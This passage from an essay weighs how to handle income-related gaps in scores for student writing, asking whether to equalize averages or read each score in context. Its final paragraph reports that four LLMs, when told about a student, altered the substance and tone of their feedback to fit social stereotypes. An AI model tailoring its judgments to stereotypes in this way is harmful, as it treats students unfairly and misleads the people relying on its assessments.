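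Kunievsky and Pertusi estimate that style and differences in scoring together make up 31 percent of the gap. Even if all of that were bias, matching human scores would be a smaller error than equalizing the averages. But the share they attribute to content may include about 0.28 points that come from length. If those points were also undeserved, bias would account for nearly three-quarters of the gap, and equalizing the averages would be the smaller error. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether longer essays deserve the extra points.

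Adjusting scores to make the averages equal can also hide unequal teaching. If schools in poorer areas teach less writing, a lower average score is evidence of that, and a state that adjusts the scores loses a reason to provide more teaching. With an outside measure of writing, testers could estimate $q$ and aim for that instead of equal averages.

### Reading scores in context

A college can consider each score in light of the student's school and family without changing the scores. Suppose two applicants both get a 4, but the average is 2.8 at the first applicant's school and 4.1 at the second's. The first applicant writes much better than classmates who had the same teaching. If good teaching would help both applicants, the first may have more room to improve.

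The case for considering income alongside scores is about how well students will write later, not how well they write now. Because human scores contain random error, low-income students in PERSUADE who get a 5 probably write slightly worse on average than higher-income students who get a 5. A college that wanted only the best estimate of applicants' current writing would therefore have to adjust low-income students' scores down relative to those of higher-income students. To justify adjusting them up, it would need evidence that low-income students later catch up with or overtake others who entered with the same score.

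Critics can point out that context is often measured badly. Comparing students with their classmates, for example, would help a wealthy student at a poor school and hurt a low-income student at a wealthy one. Admitting students with weaker writing also doesn't help them unless the college then teaches them to write. Considering context makes little sense when a score certifies a skill. A state that wants to know whether a third grader can write a clear paragraph should apply the same standard to everyone, then give more help to those who fall short.

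Dropping tests wouldn't avoid the problem. The Fordham Institute's *Do College Admissions Exams Drive Higher Education Inequities?* argues that other parts of an application show gaps similar to those in exam scores. A college that reads test scores in context therefore has the same reason to read essays and activities that way.

People are better placed than LLM graders to consider context. The Learning Agency's *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* reports that four LLMs, when given information about the student, changed the substance and tone of their feedback on the same essay to fit social stereotypes. A college can avoid this by having the software score each essay without a description of the applicant, then having admissions officers consider the applicant's circumstances.
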